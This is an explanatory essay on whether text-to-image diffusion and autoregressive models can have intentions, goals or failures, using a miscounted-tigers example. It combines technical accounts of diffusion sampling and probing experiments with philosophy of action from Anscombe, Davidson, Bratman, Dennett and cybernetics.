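# Whether Generative Image Models Can Have Goals, Intentions or Failures

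## What is a text-to-image model, and what is being asked about it?

A text-to-image model is a trained neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The prompt can be a few words or several paragraphs long, and the picture may look like a photograph, a woodcut or a page from a comic. The first modern example, alignDRAW, was developed at the University of Toronto in 2015 and made pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. OpenAI's DALL-E made the technique widely known in January 2021, and Midjourney and Stable Diffusion followed in 2022. General chat products such as ChatGPT now include image generation.

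People talk about text-to-image models much as they would about an illustrator. They say that the model tried to get the hands right, or that it failed to spell the shop sign. Much of this is harmless shorthand, like saying that the car doesn't want to start, but some of it might be literally true. Finding out which parts are true requires understanding both what words like "tried" require and how the models work.

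Take an invented case. Someone types "six tigers in the snow" into an image product. A few seconds later a handsome picture comes back, with low winter light and convincing fur, and there are five tigers in it. (Nothing turns on whether some particular product of today would get the count right.)

Suppose the input contained the word "six" and the output contained five tigers. That description assumes nothing about the model's aims or the standard it should meet. Saying that the model tried to draw six seems to imply that the process included an aim of drawing six and missed it. Saying that it meant to draw six attributes a state to the model, one that would have been there even if the power had gone off halfway through. Saying that it failed to draw six may assume less. Anyone can see that the number of tigers doesn't match the prompt, but calling the mismatch the model's failure assumes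 that the prompt sets a standard for the model.

### How a diffusion model works

Most of the well-known image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) still describes diffusion as the dominant approach to text-to-image generation. During training, the network learns to reverse a fixed process that gradually turns pictures into noise (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025).

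Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe in the form that later work took over. The spoiling half is one line:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is a clean training picture, written as a long list of numbers for the colours of its pixels, and ε (epsilon) is an equally long list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The step number t runs from 1 to T, which Ho and colleagues set at 1,000, and x_t is the noisy picture at step t. The number ᾱ_t ("alpha-bar"), which is between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original picture remains at that step. It is the product of the factors α_1 to α_t, where each α is 1 minus a small amount of noise, β.

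In their experiments the dose of noise grew evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, which makes the weight on the original picture about 0.95 at step 100, 0.28 at step 500 and 0.006 at step 1,000, when hardly anything of a tiger is left. This process is a mixing rule and involves no learning, and a computer can calculate any step directly.

The learning comes in with the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can:

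E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

The network is ε_θ, where θ stands for its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. It takes the spoiled picture x_t, the step number t and the caption c in numerical form, and outputs an estimate of the noise ε that was mixed in. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between the true noise and the estimate. E means the average of that sum over captioned training pictures, random draws of noise and random steps. During training, a program repeats the same procedure a huge number of times. It picks a picture and a step, mixes in noise, runs the network, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Estimating the noise amounts to estimating the picture, because anyone who has x_t and ε can solve the mixing rule for x_0.

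Ho and colleagues' networks generated small photographs and pictures of churches and bedrooms without any text input. The caption, c, came in later work. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) passed the prompt through a text encoder, a network that turns words into lists of numbers, and fed the result into the denoising network through cross-attention. In a cross-attention layer, each region of the half-formed picture receives its own weighted mixture of the information from the words. They also ran the diffusion model on a compressed version of the picture instead of on its pixels. A separate network, the autoencoder, first compresses each picture into a much smaller grid of numbers. The diffusion model works on this grid, and the autoencoder's second half expands the finished grid into a picture. This saves a great deal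 of computing because much of the detail in pixels is too fine for anyone to notice.

The loss compares the noise added to an existing picture with the network's estimate of that noise, at a single step. In this basic form of training, the network never generates a complete picture from noise, and no part of the formula counts animals. The word "six" in a caption can affect the weights only to the extent that it helps predict the noise in the accompanying picture. The formula alone does not settle whether a network trained this way could have anything like an aim.

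### Making one picture

Running the trained model to get a picture is known as sampling, and it is a loop.

1. Fill x_T with random noise. There is no hidden picture underneath.
2. Run the network on the current x_t, the step number and the prompt, which gives an estimate of the noise.
3. Subtract a scaled portion of that estimate, add a little fresh noise, and call the result x_{t−1}.
4. Repeat down to step 1, where the program adds no fresh noise, and output x_0.

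In symbols, with the prompt put in, the update that Ho and colleagues use is

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t, c)) + σ_t · z

where z is the fresh noise and σ_t sets its size. The fraction in front of ε_θ makes each correction partial: the loop removes some of the estimated noise, then asks for a new estimate from the slightly cleaner result.

Lai and colleagues describe sampling as a refinement from coarse structure to fine detail. If that holds for the tigers, their number is presumably set early, when the picture is just a few smudges, and later steps add fur and whiskers to each smudge. A different random start can lead to a different picture, so the same model with the same prompt might produce five tigers on one run and six on the next.

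Lai and colleagues also show that three descriptions of the process are mathematically equivalent. In the first, the model removes noise. In the second, it moves a sample towards regions where pictures are more probable. In the third, it carries the sample along a smooth path, with a learned velocity at every point. The second sounds more purposeful than the first, though all three describe the same kind of computation.

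Many recent models start from the third description. *DiTailed* (Taioli et al., 2026) explains that rectified flow models learn straight paths between noise and pictures, so they need fewer steps. It also notes that the network has changed from the U-Net, a design built around image filters, to the transformer, the design behind language models. Neither rectified flow nor the transformer adds a count of tigers.

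### Guidance

Left at that, a diffusion model follows its prompt rather loosely, and developers usually add guidance, a weighted push towards the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, worked out the common version. During training the program sometimes blanks out the label, so that a single network learns to estimate noise both with and without it. During sampling the program runs the network both ways at every step and exaggerates the difference. Ho and Salimans used class labels, such as the dog breed malamute. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the form for captions:

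ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅))

The symbol ∅ is the empty caption, s is the guidance scale, and ε̃ is the adjusted estimate that replaces the plain one in the loop. (Ho and Salimans write the strength as w, where s = 1 + w.) At s = 1 the empty-caption terms cancel, leaving the plain estimate. If the estimate for one number in the grid is 0.2 without the caption and 0.3 with it, then at s = 5 the sampler uses 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7, well above both of the network's estimates.

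*Generative Models* (2026) reports that stronger guidance makes samples match the prompt better but also makes them less diverse. Ho and Salimans found the same kind of trade-off when using labels, with individual pictures improving as the pictures became more alike.

An earlier technique used a separate image classifier, a network that labels pictures, and pushed each sample in whatever direction raised the classifier's confidence in the right label. Ho and Salimans worried that this resembled an attack on the classifier. Since the usual quality scores also rest on classifiers, a method might score well by exploiting the classifiers' errors. Their own method uses no classifier. "A push towards the prompt" is a fair summary of its formula, but they add that the guided estimate does not, in general, correspond to climbing any single score for fit with the label, because the networks behind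 it are not constrained in a way that would guarantee such a score exists. Somebody chooses the setting s for each run, and it is not stored in the weights.

### Pictures as sequences of tokens

The main alternative uses the same method as language models. A network called a tokenizer first converts each training picture into a sequence of tokens, which are codes from a fixed vocabulary that each stand roughly for a patch of the image. An autoregressive model then learns to predict each token from the prompt and the tokens before it. To make a picture, a program runs the model repeatedly, adding one token each time, and then uses the tokenizer to decode the finished sequence. The first DALL-E worked this way, as *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) recounts, and so did Google's Parti. A newer variant, VAR, predicts a coarse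 version of the whole image first and then finer ones.

A diffusion model revises the entire picture at every step, whereas a plain token model fixes one patch before moving to the next. Four tigers may therefore be final before it starts the fifth. Its training signal is still broadly similar to a diffusion model's, and rewards good prediction of what comes next in existing pictures.

*Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes hybrid models in which a single transformer generates text token by token and images by diffusion or flow.

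The designs of open models are public, and *Exploring Attention Sinks* places FLUX.1, Z-Image, Qwen-Image and Hunyuan-Image among the diffusion transformers. The designs of the big commercial products are less clear. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) presents image generation as a native part of GPT-4o, the company's general model at the time, and states that it is autoregressive, whereas DALL·E is a diffusion model. Yet one of the sample pictures OpenAI released at the feature's launch shows a whiteboard diagram that runs from tokens through a transformer and then through diffusion to pixels, though this is thin evidence that GPT-4o uses diffusion. The newsletter Interconnects offered as its best guess that GPT-4o makes a first pass token by token and hands the result to a diffusion model.

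OpenAI has since become less forthcoming. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reports that the company declined to say whether ChatGPT Images 2.0 uses diffusion, tokens or a mixture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, doesn't describe the architecture either. Google DeepMind discloses a little more. Its *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* card names the language model Gemini 3 Flash as the basis and measures the image output in tokens. That fits an autoregressive design, but a hybrid could have the same specification. Claims about how image models work internally are therefore safest when they concern published designs.

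### What "the AI" refers to

Someone who complains that the AI failed to draw six tigers could mean any of five things by "the AI", and a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

The training process is the long series of small corrections that lowers the loss. It includes any later reward tuning, which is further training to make the model's pictures score higher with an automatic or human judge. All of this training was finished before anyone asked the model for tigers.

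The trained model is a fixed set of weights plus the instructions for using them. The tiger request ordinarily doesn't change it, and it does nothing when nobody runs it. Statements about what "the model tends to do" describe this trained model. One such statement might be that it draws five tigers in a third of all attempts when asked for six.

A run is a single pass through the sampling loop, from one random start to one picture, and lasts seconds. The five tigers in the example came from one run, and the past continuous in "it was trying to draw six" makes it sound like a remark about that run.

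Users deal with an image system, which is the product built around an image model. OpenAI's Images 2.5 card describes a system with two image models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. A language model checks each request against company policy before it reaches the image model, and a monitor inspects the inputs and then the finished picture. When OpenAI ran Sunburst on prompts designed to provoke forbidden images, these checks blocked 21.9% of the cases, so no image appeared. A user might then say that the AI refused, although the checks blocked the image and the image model refused nothing. OpenAI also uses "the model" loosely, since in the card's opening lines it means ChatGPT Images 2.5, the whole product.

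Other parts of the system can alter the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning and tool use around image generation. Some systems also plan a picture and check the result. On hostile prompts, 22.0% of the images from the standard mode broke policy, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. OpenAI says this is because it trained the thinking model to turn such requests into safe ones. A picture that differs from what the user asked for may therefore match a prompt the user never wrote. Interconnects makes a related complaint about older systems, in which one model rewrote the prompt and another made the image. When a user asked for no elephants and got one anyway, it was hard to tell which model had caused the error.

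The last thing "the AI" could refer to is the company. Its staff certainly have intentions, including about what the product should do with a prompt that contains a number. Whether a company has intentions beyond those of its people is an old dispute that is not specific to image models. The user also had an intention, which was to get six tigers, but nobody uses "the AI" to mean the user.

### Words that are easy to run together

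An intention is a state of being set on doing or bringing about something. Intentionality is a different property, that of being about something. A belief that snow is white has intentionality, and so does a photograph of a tiger, though neither is set on anything. Even if a pattern of numbers inside a network is about tigers, that would not settle whether the network intended to produce six of them. Engineers also use "intent" for what the user wants, as when Lai and colleagues write that guidance can steer sampling "to reflect user intent".

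A goal, as the term is used here, is an end state towards which behaviour tends. Philosophers dispute whether having one requires a mind. A function is what a thing is supposed to do because of its design, its use or the history that explains why it exists. A corkscrew in a drawer has a function even though it isn't pursuing anything. When a dog chases a ball, its goal is to catch the ball, but that isn't the dog's function.

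A thing fails when it falls short of a standard that applies to it. A merely bad result is one that somebody would rather not have had. If a gambler needs a six and rolls a five, the result is bad, but nothing is wrong with the die. A pocket calculator that shows 5 for 3 + 3 has failed. When a prompt asks for six tigers and the picture shows five, the case might be like either of these, depending on what, if anything, makes "six" a standard for whatever produced the picture. How good the picture looks doesn't settle the question, because that is separate from prompt fidelity, which is how far a picture shows what the prompt asked for.

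## Can an image model have intentions?

To say that the model meant to draw six tigers is to credit it with an intention. The five tigers on the screen don't refute that claim, because people often fail to do what they intend, but they don't support it either. Whether the model had the intention depends on what else happened during the run, and philosophers disagree about what would have to happen for it to have one.

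The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention separates three uses of the word. A painter can intend to paint tigers next week, she can mix grey with the further intention of shading the snow, and she can do something intentionally, as opposed to knocking over the water jar by accident. Nobody supposes that an image model has plans for the future, so the complaint about the tigers must concern what the run was doing and for what purpose. The simplest case to test is one run of a plain diffusion model, with no language model planning or checking the picture.

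### Acting for reasons, and knowing what one is doing

Much of the modern debate goes back to a book by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. She held that people act intentionally when they act for the kind of reason they could give in answer to "Why are you doing that?" An action can also be intentional under one description and not under another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry gives the example of someone who intentionally turns on a light and, by doing so, unintentionally alerts a burglar. Similarly, a painter who loses count and paints five tigers intended to paint tigers, but not five of them. So the miscount doesn't rule out that the run drew tigers intentionally.

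In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) also holds that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. Someone stirring soup doesn't look at her hand to know that she is stirring. Anscombe contrasts this with the muscle spasm people sometimes have as they fall asleep. They know about the spasm without looking, but they don't know its cause that way.

In Anscombe's best-known illustration, a shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes in. Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that when a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket.

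Training a diffusion model resembles the detective's job, because the program adjusts the network until its estimate fits a fixed picture. Sampling looks more like shopping, because at each step the program changes the picture to fit the estimate. But a shopper checks the basket against the list, and the sampling loop has no step that counts the tigers and compares the result with the prompt.

Anscombe's requirement of knowledge is harder to meet. The network outputs only estimates of noise, so nothing in a run could answer "Why?" A user could ask the chat product why the picture has five tigers, and a language model might reply that five made for a more balanced composition. If the language model based that reply on the finished picture, the reply rests on observation, like the detective's list.

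Failing this test may not rule out intention, though. Frey (2016), in *Action, Practical Knowledge, and the Good*, notes that many philosophers reject the knowledge requirement even for people, and think people often act intentionally without knowing it. For example, someone throwing darts at a distant board in bad light may be intentionally hitting the bullseye without knowing that she is. If people can intend without such knowledge, its absence can't rule out intention in a model. The model would still need a reason for what it does, and other accounts give more detail on what having a reason involves.

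### Desires, beliefs and plans

The American philosopher Donald Davidson held, in his early work, that to have an intention is to have a desire for some goal and a belief about how to reach it. A painter might want six tigers in her picture and believe that one more behind the birch will make six. In the causal theory that grew out of this view, an action is intentional only if the desire and belief cause it in the right way. If wanting a sixth tiger makes the painter so excited that her hand jerks and leaves a tiger-shaped blot, she hasn't painted that tiger intentionally.

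In an image model, the encoded prompt is the best candidate for the desire. It is present throughout the run, specifies tigers, and pushes the picture towards them. A candidate for the belief is harder to find. The network would need a state representing that a certain change will produce a sixth tiger, and a different belief would have to lead to a different change. Nothing in the sampling loop requires such a pair. The weights might still contain something like it, but showing that would require evidence from inside the network.

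Davidson later set a stricter condition, arguing that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires in the relevant sense. He took this to mean only humans. An image model takes language as input but can't respond in it.

Many philosophers of action now think that intentions can't be reduced to desires and beliefs. The main influence on this view is Michael Bratman, who treats an intention as a commitment to a plan. Someone who has decided to draw six tigers stops weighing six against seven. Her intention then guides her later choices, such as how much room to leave on the paper and where to put the last tiger.

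A run also settles its rough composition early, which looks a little like commitment but may be closer to concrete setting. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) changed the number in the prompt for a few steps at a time and then restored the original. In all three models they timed, substituting a small number moved the count towards that number only in the earliest steps. A painter told halfway through to paint four objects can drop her plan or stick to it, but a run does neither when the number changes late, because the number word no longer affects the count. Any commitment would have to be in the half-made picture, since the basic loop carries forward no other record of earlier steps.

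### Prediction as the test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett required much less. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards something means treating it as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever makes sense given them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes his line that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way counts as an intentional system. On this view, there is no further question about whether it really has those beliefs and desires.

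We can assume that a run intends whatever its prompt specifies, then check how accurate the resulting predictions are. Yue and Vance's data are suitable for this test, though they used everyday objects, such as cream pitchers, instead of tigers. For each kind of object, they fixed the starting noise and changed only the number in the prompt. People who never saw the prompts then counted the objects in 3,088 of the pictures.

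Their main measure, which they call order, uses pairs of pictures made from the same noise but with different counts. It is the share of those pairs in which the larger request produced more objects. A score of 1 means that a larger request always gave the larger count, and 0.5 means that the number word had no direction at all. These are the results for five openly available models, with 16 kinds of object each:

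| Model | Order, 2 to 8 requested | Order, 12 to 25 requested | Exactly right, 12 to 30 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.80 | 0.57 | 4% |
| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.65 | 3% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 0.89 | 0.73 | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 | 21% |

The samples are small, so much of the ranking past ten is uncertain, but the drop is clear. Six tigers would fall in the range where the stance predicts well, since asking for more usually produces more.

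When asked for more than ten objects, some of the models make errors that a painter trying to match the number wouldn't. Even a painter who is bad at counting draws more objects for thirty than for twelve. FLUX.1-dev's median count fell to one or two objects when the prompt asked for thirty. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's median was between 4.5 and 8.5 objects for every request above ten. In that range, changing the requested number changed its count about as much as changing the random seed did, and in no consistent direction.

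A simple rule predicts how many objects a model will draw without mentioning intentions: the count tends to rise with the number in the prompt, up to about ten. For six objects, it gives the same prediction as Dennett's intentional stance, and for thirty it gives a better one in the models that stop at about ten. A follower of Dennett could fairly reply that the stance only has to be useful, and that it is useful for six, but the simpler rule predicts that case equally well.

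Most defenders of the causal theory wouldn't accept prediction as the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as realists, who think it right to ascribe a mental state to a system only if it has an internal state with the right content. On their view, an image model can have intentions only if something inside it has content.

### Are the model's inner states about anything?

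An intention to draw six tigers is about tigers. If nothing inside the network is about anything, the search for intentions can stop there.

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) investigated whether the internal activity of Stable Diffusion version 1 encoded which parts of a picture belong to the main object and how far away each part is. The model's developers had trained it on flat pictures without explicit depth information.

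They used a linear probe. As a network runs, each layer outputs a grid of numbers called activations. A linear probe takes the activations at one place in the grid, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train the weights so that the sum distinguishes, for example, "main object" from "background". A probe this simple can't do much computation, so if it succeeds, the activations probably already contained the answer in a fairly direct form.

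Chen and her colleagues generated 1,000 pictures, each in 15 denoising steps. They took the correct answers from two existing programs, one that outlines the most prominent object and one that estimates depth. They threw out pictures that were corrupted or explicit, and those without depth or a detectable main object. They used 246 of the remaining 617 to train the probes and 371 to test them. They trained a separate probe for each of the network's 16 self-attention layers at each step.

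The score for the outlines is the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), which is 1 when two outlines coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. At the last step, the probes on layers in the second half of the network averaged 0.85. The average depth error was 0.47, where lower is better. Probes on a copy of the network with random weights did much worse, with a best Dice coefficient of 0.30 and a smallest depth error of 0.95.

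The information also appeared early. By step 5 the scores were 0.84 and 0.53, although the picture still looked like heavy noise to a person. The outlining program couldn't find the main object in those pictures, and the depth program failed until about step 11.

All this shows that the information is there, but the network might not use it. To test this, Chen and colleagues shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction, in pictures 512 pixels wide. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. They left the prompt, the starting noise and the weights alone. In roughly 1,850 trials, the main object in the new picture overlapped the shifted outline with a median score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture. Similar edits to the depth information, over the first three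 steps, gave a median error of 0.63, compared with 1.02 without the edit. In a few examples edited by hand, they inserted a second object and then raised its depth value, which moved it into the background.

An overlap of 0.69 is some way from perfect, and the correct answers came from other programs, not people. Still, it is good evidence that the network encodes something about a scene and uses it to make the picture. It is harder to say whether the network's internal state is about a scene. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what it takes to have representational mental states is among the most controversial questions in the philosophy of mind. A permissive view would accept a state that carries information and has its effects because of that information. A stricter view would also require that the state could be wrong. The tigers are an odd case for this view because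 there were never any real tigers in real snow for the network to be wrong about. Its inner layout can only match, or fail to match, the picture it is helping to produce.

These experiments are now part of the subject's history, since they concern one early model. *DreamReader* (2026) introduces a toolkit for reading and altering activations across different diffusion models, but it still describes causal analysis of these models as fragmented and mostly limited to isolated probing. Researchers have more tools than they did in 2023, but no general account of what image models represent.

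### Representing a scene without intending to draw it

Even if the network represents five tigers, with the nearest on the left, that representation alone is not an intention to draw them. A driver skidding on ice may vividly and accurately picture hitting the wall ahead without intending to hit it, even if she is causing the crash by braking too hard. A forecast and an intention can have the same content, but they lead to different actions. The driver will steer away from the wall if she can, whereas someone who intends to hit it will correct her course towards it.

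In the depth experiments, Chen and colleagues changed the object's position in the network's internal representation, and the object moved in the finished picture too. This would happen whether they had edited an intention or a working sketch that nothing in the system aimed to carry out, so the experiments can't distinguish between the two.

Number words give a clearer case, because the model represents the requested number but doesn't use it to guide the drawing. Yue and Vance trained a simple regression on the encoded prompts of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, leaving out some number words, and then tested it on those. It put pairs of large numbers in the right order 89% of the time, so the encoding carries the size of the number. The model can also draw large crowds. When Yue and Vance began sampling from a noisy grid that already contained the right number of objects, people found the requested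 count in 59% of the pictures, compared with 4% for the prompt alone. They also amplified the number word, altered the text inputs and trained the model further on counted crowds, but none of this gave large numbers a clear direction. An intention to draw twenty-five objects should guide the drawing better than this encoding does.

### A definition that could apply to machines

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) try to define intention precisely enough to test for it in AI systems. They treat an intended outcome as one of the agent's reasons for acting. Their test is to suppose that the outcome would have happened anyway. If some other action would then have been just as good for the agent, they count the outcome as intended.

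Their formal version uses a causal diagram made up of a decision, chance events and utilities, which are numbers for how well things go for the agent. The diagram shows the world as the agent takes it to be. Write π for the policy that the agent followed, π′ for one that it could have followed instead, and U for total utility. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes O if some set of outcomes Y, which includes O, satisfies

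E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

The left side is the utility the agent could expect from what it did. The right side is the utility it could expect from the alternative if everything in Y stayed the same. No smaller set may satisfy the inequality. The full definition also ties each outcome to particular circumstances, so an agent doesn't count as intending an outcome that luck would have brought about anyway.

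One of their examples is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To apply the formula with invented numbers, suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob, the trouble of starting a fire subtracts 1, and he doesn't care about the car. Starting the fire is then worth 9 to him. If the payout were coming anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10, which is at least 9, so Bob intended to get the payout. If only the loss of the car were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 0, so he didn't intend to destroy it. Guaranteeing both the payout and the loss of the car also satisfies the inequality, but guaranteeing the payout alone is enough, so the car is excluded under the rule about smaller sets.

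Since nobody can read utilities like Bob's off an AI system, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which one fixes an outcome in advance and sees whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that changes policy only for a strict gain and is robustly optimal, meaning that it picks the policy with the highest expected utility under every possible intervention. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the approach assumes a system that uses a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way, and that it is unclear how far this holds for systems such as language models.

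Ward and colleagues also report a case where a naive reading of the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. They suggest that the added sentence may have changed how GPT-4 interpreted the text, or which of its goals took priority. The refusal therefore need not mean that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, as the naive reading implies.

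This problem is worse for image models. Yue and Vance report that when prompts asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for more than ten objects, changing "a photo of" to "a photograph of" shifted the number of objects in the image, as counted automatically, about four-fifths as much as changing the requested number did. A change in the output is therefore poor evidence that an edit to the prompt changed any reason the model had.

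It is also unclear what the utility would be, since nothing scores the picture during an ordinary run. If the utility were a match with the number of objects requested in the prompt, a robustly optimal system would repair a bad start. Yue and Vance tested three models by planting one number of objects in the noisy grid and requesting a different number in the prompt. The models drew the requested number in at most 3.5% of the pictures and kept the planted number in 50 to 64%, after a correction for chance.

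That test isn't entirely fair, because these runs began at about the point where number words stop having an effect. But when Yue and Vance started earlier, from a crowd between two requested sizes, a large number word still barely changed the count. The model might match a request for six better than it matched requests for the larger crowds in these experiments. On the available evidence, though, an image model isn't robustly optimal at matching numbers. The definition would no longer pick out intentions if we could choose any utility that the model does maximise, such as "produce whatever these weights produce", because every machine would then be optimal.

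### The case against intention, and the case for a thin kind

We can explain the five tigers without attributing an intention to the model. The user wanted six, the developers wanted a product that gets numbers right, and the prompt, the weights and the random start account for the rest. A denial of intention should rest on this explanation rather than on the fact that the model is only doing arithmetic. People readily attribute an intention to the model because they do the same with other things. In *What Do AI-Generated Images Want?* (2025), the art historian Amanda Wasielewski links talk of AI's desires to a long-standing human impulse to attribute beliefs to things that people have made. Psychologists found decades ago that people see beliefs and desires even in the movements of animated shapes.

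One objection is that the same argument would deny intentions to people. A complete account of a painter's nerves and muscles might not mention tigers either, even though she meant to paint them. List, a philosopher in Munich, argues that a description of the low-level mechanism doesn't make a higher-level description in terms of agency false, in people or in machines. That is right, so a denial that image models have intentions has to hold at the higher level too. For a single run, it does seem to. If we replace "it meant to draw six" with "the prompt specified six, and images usually match the prompt for small counts", we predict and explain the result just as well. A similar replacement for the painter would leave a great deal unexplained, such as why she left a gap by the birch and swore when she recounted. The denial is therefore a claim about this kind of model, and it might not hold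 for a system built differently.

Someone who disagrees could define a thin intention as an inner state that represents a result, forms before it, and helps bring it about. This definition wouldn't require consciousness or self-knowledge, and by it the run may well have had an intention. The layout of the scene forms within a few steps, and altering it changes the picture. For small numbers, the number word also pushes the count in the right direction.

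List's paper offers some support for the view that image models can have intentions. It is about free will, which he says requires intentional agency, real alternatives and control over one's actions. He starts from Dennett, but argues that when we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent, this is evidence that it is one, not what makes it one. The evidence is especially strong if we can't do without that explanation. Physicists believe in gravity for a similar reason. So if the best explanations of image models had to mention the models' intentions, that would count in favour of real agency, even if nobody had found the intentions in the weights.

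But List himself refuses to attribute choice to a thermostat or a simple chess computer, because we can explain both just as well without it. We can explain a run of an image model without it too. List allows that a system might be so complex that explanations without agency become impractical, and nobody can explain a picture weight by weight. But Yue and Vance explain much about counts using only number words, noise and steps. List's condition for control is also hard for an image model to meet. He says that a mental state controls an action if the agent wouldn't have acted that way without it, and would act that way again with it in similar circumstances. Two runs that differ only in their random start are in very similar circumstances, yet one may produce five tigers and the other six.

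The thin definition is also too broad. A player-piano roll encodes a tune, exists before the sound, and brings about that tune, but nobody thinks it intends to play anything. The roll has no tendency to return to the tune when something disrupts it. Whether such a tendency would amount to an intention, or only to a goal, is a separate question. Image models show some of this tendency for kinds of object. When Yue and Vance planted a grid of one object and asked for twenty of another with a similar shape, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium repainted most of the grid as the requested object in 75% of the pictures. It made no comparable correction to the number of objects. If a run like the one in the example has even a thin intention, it is more plausibly to draw tigers than to draw six of them.

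## Does pursuing a goal require intention?

Unlike a player-piano roll, a thermostat corrects for disturbances. If someone leaves the door open, it brings the room back to 20 degrees. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes 20 degrees the thermostat's goal. On the strictest view, a goal is something that an agent represents and wants, so a thermostat has one only in the sense that the person who built it or set the dial does.

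This way of thinking goes back at least to Aristotle, who held that plants and animals have a source of change inside them, whereas a bed or a coat gets its purpose from a craftsman. Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, point out that even critics of purpose in biology accept purposes that come from a person's mind, as the craftsman's do. They quote the biologist John Reiss, who finds nothing puzzling in "I went to the store to buy bread". The later purchase can't have caused the trip, but a desire for bread came first and could have.

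Tying goals to minds is attractive mainly because an end that hasn't happened yet, and may never happen, can't cause anything, but a present thought of it can. The strict view also easily handles two cases that are difficult for rival views. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever someone drops it, but hardly anyone believes it is pursuing the bottom. On the strict view it isn't, because it represents nothing and wants nothing. Explorers could search for El Dorado even though the golden city didn't exist, because they had an idea of it.

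If pursuing a goal requires intention, much of the language of biology becomes metaphor. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, describe a bacterium that swims towards food and keeps recovering when the water or its own clumsy steering knocks it off course. They grant that a bacterium can't literally seek, know or try, but they bet that science will never be able to describe such behaviour, or the growth of an embryo, without mentioning goals.

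Even the strict view links goals more closely to minds than to intentions. A cat can want a bird and picture catching it without the settled commitment to a plan that Bratman means by intention.

### Feedback

A famous attempt to define purpose without referring to minds came out of the Second World War. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state of things and a target. The two men developed the idea with Arturo Rosenblueth in a short paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943).

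In that paper Rosenblueth and colleagues propose that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals coming back to a system restrain it from overshooting. A machine that someone has aimed at a lamp in advance, with no means of adjusting its course on the way, doesn't qualify even if it hits the lamp. A good thermostat does, and the rule it follows can be as simple as this:

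u = K · (r − y)

Here r is the set temperature, y is the current temperature, K is a constant that determines how strongly the heater responds, and u is the amount of heating. With r at 20 degrees, y at 17 and K at half a kilowatt per degree, the heater runs at 1.5 kilowatts. When the room reaches 19 degrees, the heater's output drops to 0.5 kilowatts.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also write that "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time to direct the behavior". Taken literally, that would make it impossible to search for El Dorado, since a city that doesn't exist sends no signals. It would also be impossible for a dog to dig for a bone that the neighbours have already removed.

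The account still works if it drops the phrase about signals from the goal. A thermostat set to 20 degrees doesn't receive signals from 20 degrees either. It measures 17, compares that with its setting, and keeps signalling for heat even if the boiler is broken. It needs a stored standard, and the dog's memory of the bone could serve as one. But a stored standard specifies an end that may not exist, which is much of what a representation does. The revised account therefore removes the need for wanting more clearly than the need for representing.

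The marble is harder to keep out. When a marble of mass m is a small distance x from the lowest point of a round bowl of radius R, the pull back along the slope is roughly

F = −(mg/R) · x

where g is the strength of gravity. If we write the bottom as r = 0, the marble's position as y = x, and mg/R as K, this is the thermostat's rule again. An engineer would reply that the marble has no feedback because nothing measures x and sends a signal. That seems right, but it puts the weight on the word "signal", which now has to cover the chemistry of a bacterium and leave out the slope of a bowl.

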